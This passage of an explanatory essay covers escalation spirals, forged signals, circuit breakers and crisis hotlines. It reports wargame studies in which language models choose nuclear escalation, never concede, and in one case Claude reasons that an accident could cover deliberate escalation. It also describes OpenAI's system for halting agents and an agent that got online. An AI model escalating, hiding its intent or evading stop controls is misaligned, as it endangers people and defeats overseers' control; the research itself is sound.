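One starting scenario comes close to testing provocation, because one nation had already carried out a cyberattack on another. The researchers scored each nation's actions by severity, with more violent actions scoring higher. GPT-4's average score was higher in this scenario than in the peaceful one (11.8 compared with 9.8) and GPT-3.5's was lower (17.8 compared with 20.9), but both differences were within the margins of error. Of the four safety-trained models, only Llama 2 showed a clear rise, from 4.4 to 5.8. However, the scenario used a real attack rather than a forged one, and these models often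 escalated even when there had been no attack.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is the most detailed recent study. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both models announced an action, then secretly chose their actual action from 30 options. The options followed Kahn's *escalation ladder*, a list of steps from mild pressure to all-out war, with surrender and smaller concessions added at the bottom.

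Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games. The figure may be slightly too high because it counts every action at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike, including two higher levels that are only threats of all-out attack. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing.

The rules may explain much of this. The side that chose the more violent action generally gained territory, and a side that lost enough territory lost the game. In one scenario, the models' instructions stated that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. Deadlines also mattered. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

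In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) got a very different result by giving eight models single multiple-choice questions about what a government should do in a given crisis. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, although most recommended nuclear threats much more often. Both studies tested GPT-5.2.

The results are closer than they look, because players have many chances to use a nuclear weapon in each game. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If each of two players had an independent 2% chance of using one on every turn, at least one would be used in 48% of 16-turn games. The remaining gap is still large and could come from the scoring, the deadlines or the way each side responded to the other, but the studies differ in too many ways to tell which.

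Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times and found that, for 24% of the crisis questions, a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. When they added sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised a nuclear strike as an option, DeepSeek's rate of nuclear threats and use rose by 8 percentage points, but the rates for most of the other models did not change significantly. If a few sentences can change a recommendation, a spoofer may not need to forge an entire attack. But the questions had no opponent who could respond, so we can't tell from them whether an exchange between two sides would amplify the change.

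### Accidents that look like attacks

Payne's games included random accidents that resemble spoofed inputs. Whenever a model chose an action at the level of nuclear signalling or above, there was a 5%, 10% or 15% chance that the game would replace it with one that was one to three steps more violent. The chance depended on the model's own estimate of how likely a miscalculation was. The game disclosed the accident to the model but showed the opponent only the more violent action.

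If each action at nuclear levels carries a 10% risk of an accident, two sides that stay at those levels for ten turns have an 88% chance of at least one. Accidents occurred in 18 of the tournament's 21 games. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars began when an accident escalated a move by GPT-5.2. In one game, it had chosen a final warning, one step below all-out war. In the other, it had chosen several tactical strikes, which it described as limited to military targets, and the accident turned them into an attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

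No model told its opponent that an accident had been unintended, although the instructions had prompted the models to consider doing so. Some tried to use the accident instead. In one game, Claude reasoned that its own accident might provide cover for a deliberate escalation, because the opponent would see both as parts of one plan. Opponents tended to treat accidents as signs of an aggressive character. A spoofer would want the victim to react this way, blaming the other side's intentions without considering other explanations.

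But an accident differs from a forgery in several ways:

| | Accident in Payne's games | Forged attack |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | A real attack, with all its effects | No attack, or an attack by someone else |
| What the accused side knows | That it was an accident | Often nothing, until the other side responds |
| Timing | Random | The spoofer chooses it |
| When it can happen | Only once a side has reached nuclear levels | At any time, including before a crisis |

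The first difference makes a forgery easier to recover from, at least before anyone responds, because the victim can look for damage and find none. The second makes recovery harder, because a model that had an accident could have explained it, while a state accused of a forged attack doesn't know what it should explain.

Payne also didn't run matching games without accidents, so the study can't show how much the accidents added to the escalation. A small change to the rules would turn the game into a test of spoofing. The game would carry out the action a model chose, but show the opponent a more violent one and tell neither side about the switch.

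### How far human control extends

Governments don't let language models decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and they have strong reasons not to let any machine do so. A mistaken launch could destroy the country that made it. Many countries can also wait before responding to an alarm. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that AI's effect on stability will depend fundamentally on *second-strike* forces, which can retaliate even after a nuclear attack. A country with missile submarines hidden at sea can check whether an alarm is real and still respond if it is, so it gains little from launching automatically.

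According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand*, Soviet planners during the Cold War considered a system that would retaliate automatically if the leadership died. They instead built Perimeter, which left the final decision to a few officers in a bunker.

In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, as having made some commitment of this kind. These are political statements, and outsiders would find it hard to check whether a government kept its word.

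Payne cites an experimental study by Schwartz and Horowitz, which found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. For this reason, automation might also appeal to some governments that fear losing their whole arsenal in a surprise attack.

The 2024 statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not restrict drones, air defence, cyber operations or the systems that supply warning data, where automation has gone further. Altmann and Sauer note that some defensive weapons have long been able to fire at incoming missiles without a person's approval, and that some advanced systems can automatically target the source of incoming fire. This automatic targeting resembles the payroll company's response rule. US military policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force",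 but does not require a person to approve every shot.

Cyber operations may be the most vulnerable to a third party's false signals. In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, said that the United States would not let machines decide to kill. He made an exception for "things that go faster than human reaction time", such as cyber and electronic warfare. Forging a signal is often easiest in those same areas. Work added that the United States might have to reconsider its limits if a rival gave its machines more authority.

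Human control also offers limited protection against false warning data, because the person in charge still has to decide based on what the system shows. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, reports the argument that AI could make warning systems more reliable and prevent some false alarms. But a more reliable system would also make a successful forgery more convincing. Petrov doubted the alarm partly because the system was new, and an officer whose system had been right for 20 years would have less reason to doubt it.

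Nuclear and conventional forces also share some communications and warning systems. Johnson warns that a state could mistake a third party's cyberattack on its nuclear command system for the start of a rival's first strike. An automated counterattack could create the same impression if it hit a network that the targeted state used for both kinds of forces. That state's leaders would then decide for themselves whether to use nuclear weapons, as they had promised, but they would do so believing that an attack on their arsenal had already begun.

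## Circuit breakers, delays and checks on inputs

A defender who can't prevent forged signals can still limit the escalation each one causes. Some safeguards lower the loop gain, some cap the size of the exchange, and some slow it down so that a person can step in. The payroll company could add any of these to its own program without asking the freight company. The freight company's program would still respond to every attack with one twice as large.

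If the payroll company's program fired back 0.4 times what it received, the loop gain would be 0.8, and a one-kilobyte forgery would cause six kilobytes of real attacks before the exchange faded. Against a program that triples every attack, the same setting would give a gain of 1.2, and the attacks would keep growing.

A cap on the size of each burst limits the exchange whatever the other program's multiplier is, but doesn't end it. With a cap of 10 kilobytes, the payroll company's program ends up repeatedly sending 10 kilobytes and receiving 20 for as long as both programs run.

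A *rate limit* restricts how often a program may act. If the payroll company's program can attack only once a minute, each attack in the exchange is still twice the size of the last. But the twentieth, which is about a gigabyte, comes nine minutes after the forgery instead of five seconds after it, and an engineer on duty might notice by then.

The company could also give the program a daily allowance for retaliation, say 50 kilobytes. The program fires 2, 8 and 32 kilobytes, then stops because the 128 its rule requires next would exceed the allowance. The freight company's program then has nothing to answer, so it stops too, after 126 kilobytes of attacks from both sides. An allowance also stops the escalation whatever the multiplier is. But one small forgery uses up most of a day's retaliation.

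A circuit breaker is like the allowance, except that it usually resets automatically after a fixed time. Most of the evidence on how well breakers work comes from stock markets.

### Halts and price bands in US markets

All US share trading stops for at least 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. A fall of 20% closes the market for the day. According to NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), the first two halts apply only between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m., and each can happen only once a day.

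The exchanges found these levels by trial and error. They introduced their first breakers after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% on one day in October 1987. According to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study by the exchanges and several large trading firms, a breaker first tripped on 27 October 1997, after a fall of 4.5%. Prices kept falling when trading resumed half an hour later, and when the fall reached about 7%, a second breaker closed the market for the day. SEC staff thought these levels were much too low, so the exchanges raised the first level to 10%.

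The 10% threshold for halting trading was too high for the crash of May 2010, when the Dow fell about 9%. Even a 10% fall wouldn't have halted trading, because the rule stopped applying at 2:30 p.m. and the crash began minutes later. The exchanges adopted the present thresholds in 2012.

Individual shares have *price bands*, which block trades too far from a share's recent price. Regulators first approved bands of 5% for shares in large companies and 10% for most others, measured over the previous five minutes, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*. The bands doubled at the start and end of the day, though an amendment in February 2020 removed the doubling for some shares. If there is a real reason for the price to move further, a five-minute pause gives traders time to find a new one. Either band would have blocked the sales of Accenture shares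 at one cent in 2010.

A price band lets trading continue but stops an absurd price from becoming the next program's input, while a trading halt stops the programs from trading at all. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) used a computer simulation and found that the two limited price falls about equally well when they had matching settings. Bands worked less well if they moved down before the exchange had cancelled old sell orders, because unfilled orders then piled up at many prices. The simulated traders didn't know a halt was coming, so they couldn't rush to sell before it.

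The Working Group counted only 16 days since 1962 on which the S&P 500 was down 7% or more at its lowest point, enough to trip the market-wide breaker. The sharp falls of November 2026 ended well short of 7%. The index lost 4.4% on 5 November, its worst day since April 2025, according to AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026), and 3.7% on 20 November, according to AP's *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026).

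### March 2020

The present breaker has tripped on four days, all in March 2020, as investors reacted to the spread of COVID-19. The Working Group's figures show how far the S&P 500 fell on each of them:

| Date | Time of the 7% halt | Lowest point of the day | At the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
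| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

On all four days, prices fell below the halt level after trading resumed. But the Working Group found that second-to-second changes in quoted prices soon shrank to the level seen on other turbulent days that spring. Every share in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The Working Group concluded that the halts seemed to have calmed the market and had done no harm.

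The exchanges were judging their own mechanism, and prices might have settled without it. Other research found similar but more mixed results. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* estimated the halts' effect from detailed trading records. Immediately after trading resumed, prices swung more and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But the halts also increased trading, and in particular brought in buyers for the shares that had fallen most. A market needs those buyers to bring its loop gain down.

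March 2020 is an imperfect test of whether a circuit breaker can stop runaway escalation, because investors were selling in response to a real pandemic, which a 15-minute halt could not change. The five-second pause in 2010 is a better test, since the fall it interrupted had much more to do with programs reacting to each other, but researchers disagree about how much the pause helped.

### Rushing to sell before a halt

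A breaker can also cause the fall that trips it. Traders who expect a halt to trap them with shares they want to sell have a reason to sell before it comes. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. The prospect of a halt raises the loop's gain when the market is already falling. Suppose each 1% fall normally causes enough selling for another 0.5%. Bad news that initially lowers prices by 1% will eventually lower them by 2% in total. If fear of a halt raises the 0.5% to 0.9%, the total fall is 10%.

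China's stock market circuit breaker lasted four trading days at the start of January 2016. A 5% move in an index of 300 large companies halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move ended it for the day. Shine's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?* reports that on 4 January the first halt came at 1:12 p.m. and the market closed for the day at 1:33, about six minutes after trading resumed, and that on 7 January the first halt came at about 9:42 a.m. and the market had closed by about ten o'clock, half an hour after it opened.

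The regulator withdrew the breaker that night. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) quotes the regulator's spokesman, Deng Ge, as saying that the breaker was not the main reason for the slump, but that its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect". Analysts told Fortune that the two levels were too low and too close together. The US breaker of 1997 had the same faults and also closed the market soon after the first halt.

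Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, modelled the same market with and without a circuit breaker. With the breaker, prices swung much more violently as they approached the threshold, which made a halt more likely. Their analysis of real trading data supported the model. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found that the prospect of a market-wide halt may hurry buyers too. When the index came within 3% of the breaker's threshold, the pull of individual shares towards their price ceilings grew six-fold on one measure, though the sample was small.

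The Working Group looked for a magnet effect in March 2020 and found none. The index fell 6.07% on 11 March without reaching the 7% threshold for a halt, and 12.18% on 16 March without reaching the next threshold, 13%. This is weak evidence, because a magnet effect only makes a halt more likely, and five days are too few to show a change in the odds. A study by WFE, the stock exchanges' trade body, is more persuasive because it used high-frequency records of trades and quotes. It found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts.

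The Chinese and American results may both be right. A trader who expects a 15-minute pause has much less to fear than one who expects to be stuck overnight. The overnight closure in China was only two percentage points beyond the first halt, compared with 13 in the US. The Working Group drew no conclusion about what traders would do as a fall approached 20%, since the market hasn't come near that level under the present rules. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* also notes that individual investors dominate the Chinese market.

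Designers could make the threshold harder to anticipate. In the model from *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, basing a halt on price volatility instead of the size of a price drop reduces the magnet effect.

### Stopping software and AI agents

In software, a circuit breaker is code that sits between a program and a service it depends on, and counts failed requests. After, say, five failures in a row, it blocks further requests for 30 seconds and then lets one through as a test. If the test succeeds, normal traffic resumes; otherwise the breaker blocks requests for another 30 seconds.

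Such a breaker could have helped the server in the earlier example recover from the overload that retries were sustaining. If all the customers' programs stopped sending requests for 30 seconds, the server could clear a backlog of 30,000 at 1,000 requests a second. The programs would then have to resume at slightly different times, or they might overload it again.

An ordinary software breaker wouldn't stop the freight and payroll companies' programs, though, because it trips on failures, and every burst the programs fire arrives successfully. The payroll company would need a breaker that trips on something else, such as how many times its program has fired at the same owner in the past minute.

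AI developers have begun to build ways to halt agents. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that tracks the models running in the company's research and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A separate model monitors the others and can raise an alert or pause a job itself, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). Each time a job requests more output from its model, the system checks whether the job still has permission. Stopping the output can take up to 35 seconds because the system briefly stores earlier permissions, and OpenAI says it is working to shorten the delay.

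OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the company's wider safeguards. OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026, in Japanese). The need for a faster stop was clear by September, when Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026) reported an earlier incident and calls by US lawmakers for AI "kill switches".

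Thirty-five seconds is fast for people, but two programs that answer each other four times a second could exchange 140 attacks in that time. The freight and payroll companies' programs would fill their lines in the first few seconds, so the stop would end the exchange too late to keep it small. The 35 seconds also start only once somebody, or the monitoring model, has decided to intervene.

If Control Room fails, all the jobs it controls stop. Engineers call this *failing closed*, and it suits research, where an interrupted job wastes only time and money. It is riskier for a program that protects a network, because an attacker who could crash the control system would also shut off the protection.

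### Rivals may fear stopping first

When a stock exchange halts trading, all traders stop at once, so none loses out to a competitor by stopping. When no operator can halt both rivals, each has to stop on its own and may fear that the other won't.

Suppose that each company loses 5 for every minute that both programs keep fighting and nothing if both stop. If only one stops, it loses 8, because its rival's attacks go unanswered, and the one still firing loses 1. A company that thinks the other will stop with probability $q$ expects to lose $8(1-q)$ by stopping and $5(1-q) + q$ by continuing. Stopping is better only if

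$$q > \frac{3}{4}$$

So a company that is 70% sure the other will stop should keep fighting, even though both would be better off if both stopped. As in the conflict game, each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Two breakers that trip together would solve the problem only if each company trusted the other's, and neither can inspect the other's settings.

The fear is partly misplaced when the other side is a program with a fixed response rule. The freight company's program attacks only when something attacks it, so if the payroll company stops first, it will take one last burst and the exchange will end. The calculation above is for a rival that might keep attacking regardless, and the payroll company can't tell from its logs that the freight company is different.

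The payroll company could test its rival by pausing briefly. If the attacks end as soon as the last reply has arrived, the freight company was only responding. If they continue, it is attacking on its own initiative, and the payroll company can resume its defence. The test does little harm early in the exchange, when the last burst might be 64 kilobytes, but ten replies later that burst would be 64 megabytes. Armies have a harder choice, because even a ten-second pause could give a rival time to destroy irreplaceable forces.

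Organisations find it difficult to stop at the same moment even when they want to. In March 2020 CME Group, which runs the E-mini market, had no automatic link to the signal that halted share trading. Its staff heard about each halt on a conference call and stopped trading by hand about a minute later. The Working Group reports that traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts during those delays. US exchanges, unlike rival armies, rehearse their halts together four times a year. While preparing for one test in 2019, they found that they had different plans for reopening after a full-day closure.

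The two sides would also need to agree on what trips the breaker. Traders all accept the S&P 500 as a measure of the market, but the freight and payroll companies have conflicting logs of who attacked first. Each company could instead base its breaker on how much it has fired, which it knows without trusting anyone else.

Markets also have an advantage when they restart, because buyers can arrive during a halt and the loop gain may then be lower than before. Two security programs restart after a pause with the same response rules and the same gain, so the next forgery will set them off again. A pause between rivals is useful mainly because it gives people time to change those rules.

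### Tripping a breaker on purpose

A spoofer can trip a breaker on purpose to disable a system's defenses. If the payroll company's program shuts down after three counterattacks in a minute, a spoofer can send three forged attacks, wait for the shutdown, and then break in. The company can reduce this danger by making the breaker stop only the counterattacks, so the program keeps blocking intruders.

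The program could also set a separate limit for each apparent attacker, so that forgeries in the freight company's name would use up only that company's allowance. But a spoofer can forge any number of names. If each name had an allowance of 50 kilobytes and the spoofer forged 1,000 names, the program could fire up to 50 megabytes at innocent companies. It therefore also needs a limit on the total, although a spoofer with enough names can exhaust that too.

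The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (MWCB) Working Group considered basing the US breaker on the price of the E-mini or of a fund such as SPY. It preferred the S&P 500 index because a temporary surge of orders can distort the price of a single product and trip the breaker by mistake. Distorting the index by the same amount would require moving the share prices of hundreds of companies. The Working Group also recommended that a second organisation calculate the index independently, as a backup.

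The false report of explosions at the White House in 2013 moved the Dow by 1%, far too little to trip the US breaker. A spoofer would have a much better chance on a day when real news had already moved prices most of the way to the threshold. China's breaker was especially vulnerable after its first halt, when a further fall of two percentage points would close the market until the next day.

### Signed messages

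All these devices take effect only after a program has started to respond, while checks on inputs aim to stop the false signal from causing any response.

A *digital signature* is a number that a sender calculates from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the owner of the secret key signed that exact message. Without the secret key, an attacker can't produce a valid signature for a false or altered message. The sender includes the time or a serial number in what it signs so that the receiver can reject a genuine message that an attacker has recorded and sent again.

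Signatures work well for messages that a sender wants others to trust, such as sensor readings, price data and orders to fire. They don't help a program decide who attacked it. A real attacker won't sign an attack, so the missing signature on the forged kilobyte wouldn't have shown that the freight company was innocent. Source-address validation would have helped more.

A valid signature proves only where a message came from, and the source may be mistaken or compromised. In 2013, hackers posted the false report from the Associated Press's real account. The exercise data that appeared on NORAD's screens in 1979 came from inside the warning system. The report and the data would probably both have passed a signature check.

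### Two sensors and a spoofer

A second sensor can catch errors that a signature can't. Suppose a real attack happens on one day in 10,000. A sensor detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of quiet days. In a million days there are 100 real attacks, of which the sensor detects 99. There are also 999,900 quiet days, on which it raises about 1,000 false alarms. The chance that any one alarm is real is therefore

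$$\frac{99}{99 + 1{,}000} \approx 9\%$$

Now add a second sensor of the same quality, whose errors have nothing to do with the first one's. Both detect about 98 of the 100 attacks. On quiet days, both raise a false alarm together only about once in the million days. If both give the alarm, the chance of a real attack is

$$\frac{98}{98 + 1} \approx 99\%$$

The price of this certainty is small. A program that waits for both sensors misses two attacks in 100 instead of one.

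But a spoofer can ruin the calculation. If someone manages to fool both sensors on one day in 1,000, the million days include about 1,000 forged double alarms as well as the accidental one, and the chance that a double alarm is real falls to

$$\frac{98}{98 + 1{,}001} \approx 9\%$$

The second sensor then barely helps the defender. Two agreeing alarms would still look convincing to anyone who didn't know about the spoofer, and a program that fires when both sensors agree would fire at an innocent party ten times for every real attack.

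In Baliga and colleagues' example, a defender has to be more than 75% sure before retaliating. Alarms from two sensors easily meet that standard unless the sensors are spoofed, in which case they fall far short. A double alarm would be 90% reliable only if the spoofer succeeded on no more than about one day in 100,000, or once in 270 years.

A third sensor restores the 99%, but only if the spoofer can't fool it along with the other two. The number of separate systems the spoofer has to break into matters more than the number of sensors, so ten cameras on one network may count as a single sensor. Sensors in different buildings may also run the same supplier's software, with the same flaw. A designer who wants independent evidence would combine sensors that work differently.

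### Asking a person

A person is an independent check only if they look at information the program didn't use, as the officers did in 1979 when they contacted the radar stations.

Frequent false alarms also make the operator less attentive. A company with 1,000 sensors like the ones above, each watching a different machine, would get about one alarm a day, and 10 out of every 11 would be false. After a few months, the operator might dismiss a real attack as quickly as a false alarm.

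The payroll company's program could block a suspicious address at once and ask an engineer for approval only before attacking another system. If each approval took two minutes, this would slow the exchange as a rate limit would, but the engineer could also refuse.

### The cost of waiting

Every check takes time, and the delay does harm if the attack is real. Suppose each minute of delay during a real attack does the payroll company 1 unit of harm, and firing at an innocent company does 50. The payroll company can fire at once or wait for a check that is always right.

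After a single alarm, which has a 9% chance of being real, firing at once causes an average loss of 45.5, because the target is innocent 91% of the time. Waiting causes an average loss of only 0.09 a minute, so a check is worth waiting for if it takes less than about eight hours. After alarms from two sensors that haven't been spoofed, firing at once causes an average loss of only 0.5 and waiting causes 0.99 a minute, so a check is worth waiting for only if it takes less than about 30 seconds. If a spoofer can fool both sensors, the limit goes back up to about eight hours.

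A company that doesn't know about the spoofer will therefore wait 30 seconds when it should wait all day. A company that wrongly suspects a spoofer will wait too long, giving a real intruder hours to copy its files.

The company can avoid part of this trade-off by acting at once in ways it can undo. Blocking an address for ten minutes does little harm if the alarm was false and stops much of the damage if it was real. Delay also causes problems in markets. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the trading halts of January 2016 delayed traders in working out what shares were worth, and that prices became more volatile.

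Sometimes the harm from a delay comes all at once rather than building up minute by minute. The two groups of drones in Altmann and Sauer's scenario have three seconds before a missile arrives, so a check that takes four seconds is useless. Their commanders could gain time by keeping the groups further apart. At 30 kilometres instead of three, the same missile would take half a minute to arrive.

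## Hotlines and other channels for stopping an exchange

A pause between two rivals gives people time to talk, which helps only if they can reach each other. A *hotline* is a standing channel through which the parties to a possible crisis can question and reassure each other. With one, an engineer at the payroll company could ask the freight company why it had attacked, and learn within minutes that it had no record of sending the first kilobyte. The engineers could also agree to switch off both programs at the same moment, so that neither company had to stop first.

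India and Pakistan arranged a ceasefire this way on 10 May 2025, after four days of missile, drone and air strikes. Pakistan's head of military operations called his Indian counterpart at 3:35 p.m. Indian time, and they agreed to stop all firing at 5 p.m. Each side accused the other of breaking the ceasefire that evening, but it held over the following days.

### Links between Washington and Moscow

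The best-known hotline was a response to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when US officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963 and opened it that August. It used teleprinters instead of telephones because written messages give the reader time to translate and think before replying. Operators sent test messages every hour so they would soon notice if the line failed.

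Leaders first relied on the hotline in a crisis during the Six-Day War of June 1967. On 8 June Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, killing 34 people, and officials in Washington did not know at first who was responsible. US aircraft carriers sent planes towards the ship. Soviet forces nearby might have thought the planes were about to join the war against Egypt, Moscow's ally, so President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, where they were going and why. Kosygin replied that he had passed this on to Egypt's president. A third party's act had set off an American military response that the Soviet Union could easily have misread, although Israel said the attack was a mistake and not a deliberate provocation.

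A 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents requires Washington and Moscow to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if they see signs of interference with those systems, and this could create a risk of nuclear war. That would cover a spoofer feeding false data into a warning network. But each side judges for itself whether an event is serious enough to report, and there is no penalty for keeping quiet. Five days after the NORAD false alarm of 1979, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter to complain about it, but American newspapers had already reported it by then.

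The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 dealt with smaller dangers. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other so closely that they sometimes collided. The two navies agreed not to aim their weapons at each other's ships in mock attacks. They also agreed to use set signals when manoeuvring close together, so that captains could tell each other what they were about to do without calling their capitals. The navies would meet every year to go over what had gone wrong.

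In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up *nuclear risk reduction centres*, offices that are staffed around the clock and exchange routine notices, for example about missile tests. Russia and the United States were still using this channel during the war in Ukraine, when they were on opposite sides. On 21 November 2024 Russia fired a new type of missile, which could have carried nuclear warheads, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. A Kremlin spokesman said that an automatic warning had gone to the United States 30 minutes before the launch, and the Pentagon confirmed that it had received notice.

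The United States and Russia extended these arrangements to cyberattacks in June 2013. They set up a telephone line between senior officials at the White House and the Kremlin, allowed the risk reduction centres to carry questions about worrying incidents, and planned for their computer emergency teams to exchange technical data. On 31 October 2016 the Obama administration used the centres to warn Russia against interfering in the US election. Russia's reply was noncommittal, according to press reports, and it is not known whether the warning changed what Russia did.

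### When nobody picks up

American officials have repeatedly failed to get through to China in a crisis. After US bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, China's president, Jiang Zemin, did not speak to President Clinton for almost a week. When a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, Chinese officials did not answer the American ambassador's calls for about 12 hours. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his US counterpart shortly after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

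The equipment was not the problem in any of these cases. A Chinese officer may have no authority to say anything until the leadership has settled on a position. Chinese officials have also long suspected that good crisis channels would encourage US forces to operate closer to China by making accidents less dangerous. Not answering a call can also be a form of protest.

Calls have got through at other times. In October 2020 and January 2021, General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, telephoned his Chinese counterpart because intelligence reports suggested that China feared an American attack. Milley told him that none was coming. Neither side attacked, though China might not have struck first even without the calls.

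A hotline also fails if the side that knows what happened doesn't use it. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed without killing anyone. The two armies had a working hotline, but India acknowledged the accident only two days later, in a public statement. Pakistan had to decide on its response without knowing whether the launch was deliberate.

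### The hoax call to Pakistan's president

A spoofer can also attack the crisis channel. On 28 November 2008, while Indian forces were still fighting the gunmen who had attacked Mumbai, someone phoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee. The caller threatened military action if Pakistan did not act against those responsible. Pakistan put its air force on high alert for about 24 hours.

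The Pakistani newspaper *Dawn* broke the story a week later, reporting that officials had skipped some of the usual checks because the situation was so tense. The number displayed seemed to belong to India's foreign ministry, but callers can forge that number, much as a sender can forge the source address on a UDP packet. *Dawn* also reported that the impostor tried to reach the US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, but her staff's checks stopped the call. Mukherjee denied ringing Zardari and said it was worrying that a neighbouring state might act on such a call.

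A year later *Dawn* named the caller as Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant whom a Pakistani court had convicted over the murder of the American journalist Daniel Pearl, and said he had used a mobile phone in his prison cell. No court has tested this claim. In her memoir, *No Higher Honor*, however, Rice recalls asking Mukherjee about Pakistani fears that India was preparing for war. He told her that he had spoken sternly to Pakistan's foreign minister, who had misunderstood him. A real call may therefore have caused some of the alarm.

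If *Dawn*'s account is right, the case fully meets the outside-input condition but none of the others. People ordered the alert, India did not respond with an alert of its own, and Pakistan's alert ended after about a day. But a program that raised India's readiness whenever Pakistani fighters went on alert could have created a feedback loop, because Pakistan would then have seen real preparations that seemed to confirm the threat.

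Pakistani officials could have exposed the hoax by hanging up and calling the Indian foreign ministry on a number they already had. This takes a minute or two and works even against a perfect voice imitation, which is no longer hard to produce. In June 2025 an impostor used AI to imitate Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, in messages to at least three foreign ministers.

### What a denial is worth

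The original hotline was much better protected than Zardari's telephone. Each side scrambled its messages with tapes of random characters, which its embassy delivered to the other side by hand. An outsider without a matching tape could produce only gibberish. Digital signatures now give similar protection against forged messages.

Neither method can prove that a message is true. In December 1979 President Carter protested over the hotline about the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops, although Soviet commandos had just killed the head of that government. The reply did come from Brezhnev, but Carter said publicly that it was false.

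A sender can also be honestly mistaken. Governments do not always know right away what their own forces have done, and the US plan to let vetted companies attack foreign hackers would give officials more operations to check before they could deny responsibility for an attack.

A bare denial carries little information because the guilty deny things too. Suppose a government is 80% sure that a rival attacked it. An innocent rival would certainly deny it, and a guilty one would do so 95% of the time. After a denial, the chance that the rival is guilty is

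$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.95}{0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 1} \approx 79\%$$

This is still above the 75% at which the defender in Baliga and colleagues' example retaliates.

Evidence can change the estimated chance of guilt more than a denial can. Suppose an innocent rival would hand over the records of the server involved 70% of the time, and a guilty one only 10% of the time, because the records would incriminate it. If the rival hands over records that look clean, the chance of guilt falls to 36%. If it refuses, the chance rises to 92%, even though 30% of innocent governments would also refuse, perhaps to protect their secrets. Asking for evidence during a crisis can therefore make matters worse, unless both sides have agreed beforehand on what each would show.

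### The US-China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for incidents involving AI. Earlier talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, had gone badly. The US delegation brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese delegation brought foreign-policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls, according to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026, with chip export controls off the agenda, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's commerce ministry described an exchange during that round of trade talks as the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations, according to *China,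 US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

President Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September. The official Chinese list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes an AI dialogue, whose next meeting "will occur in November 2026", and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House's version, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), uses "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI. The White House also promised the next meeting "by November", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

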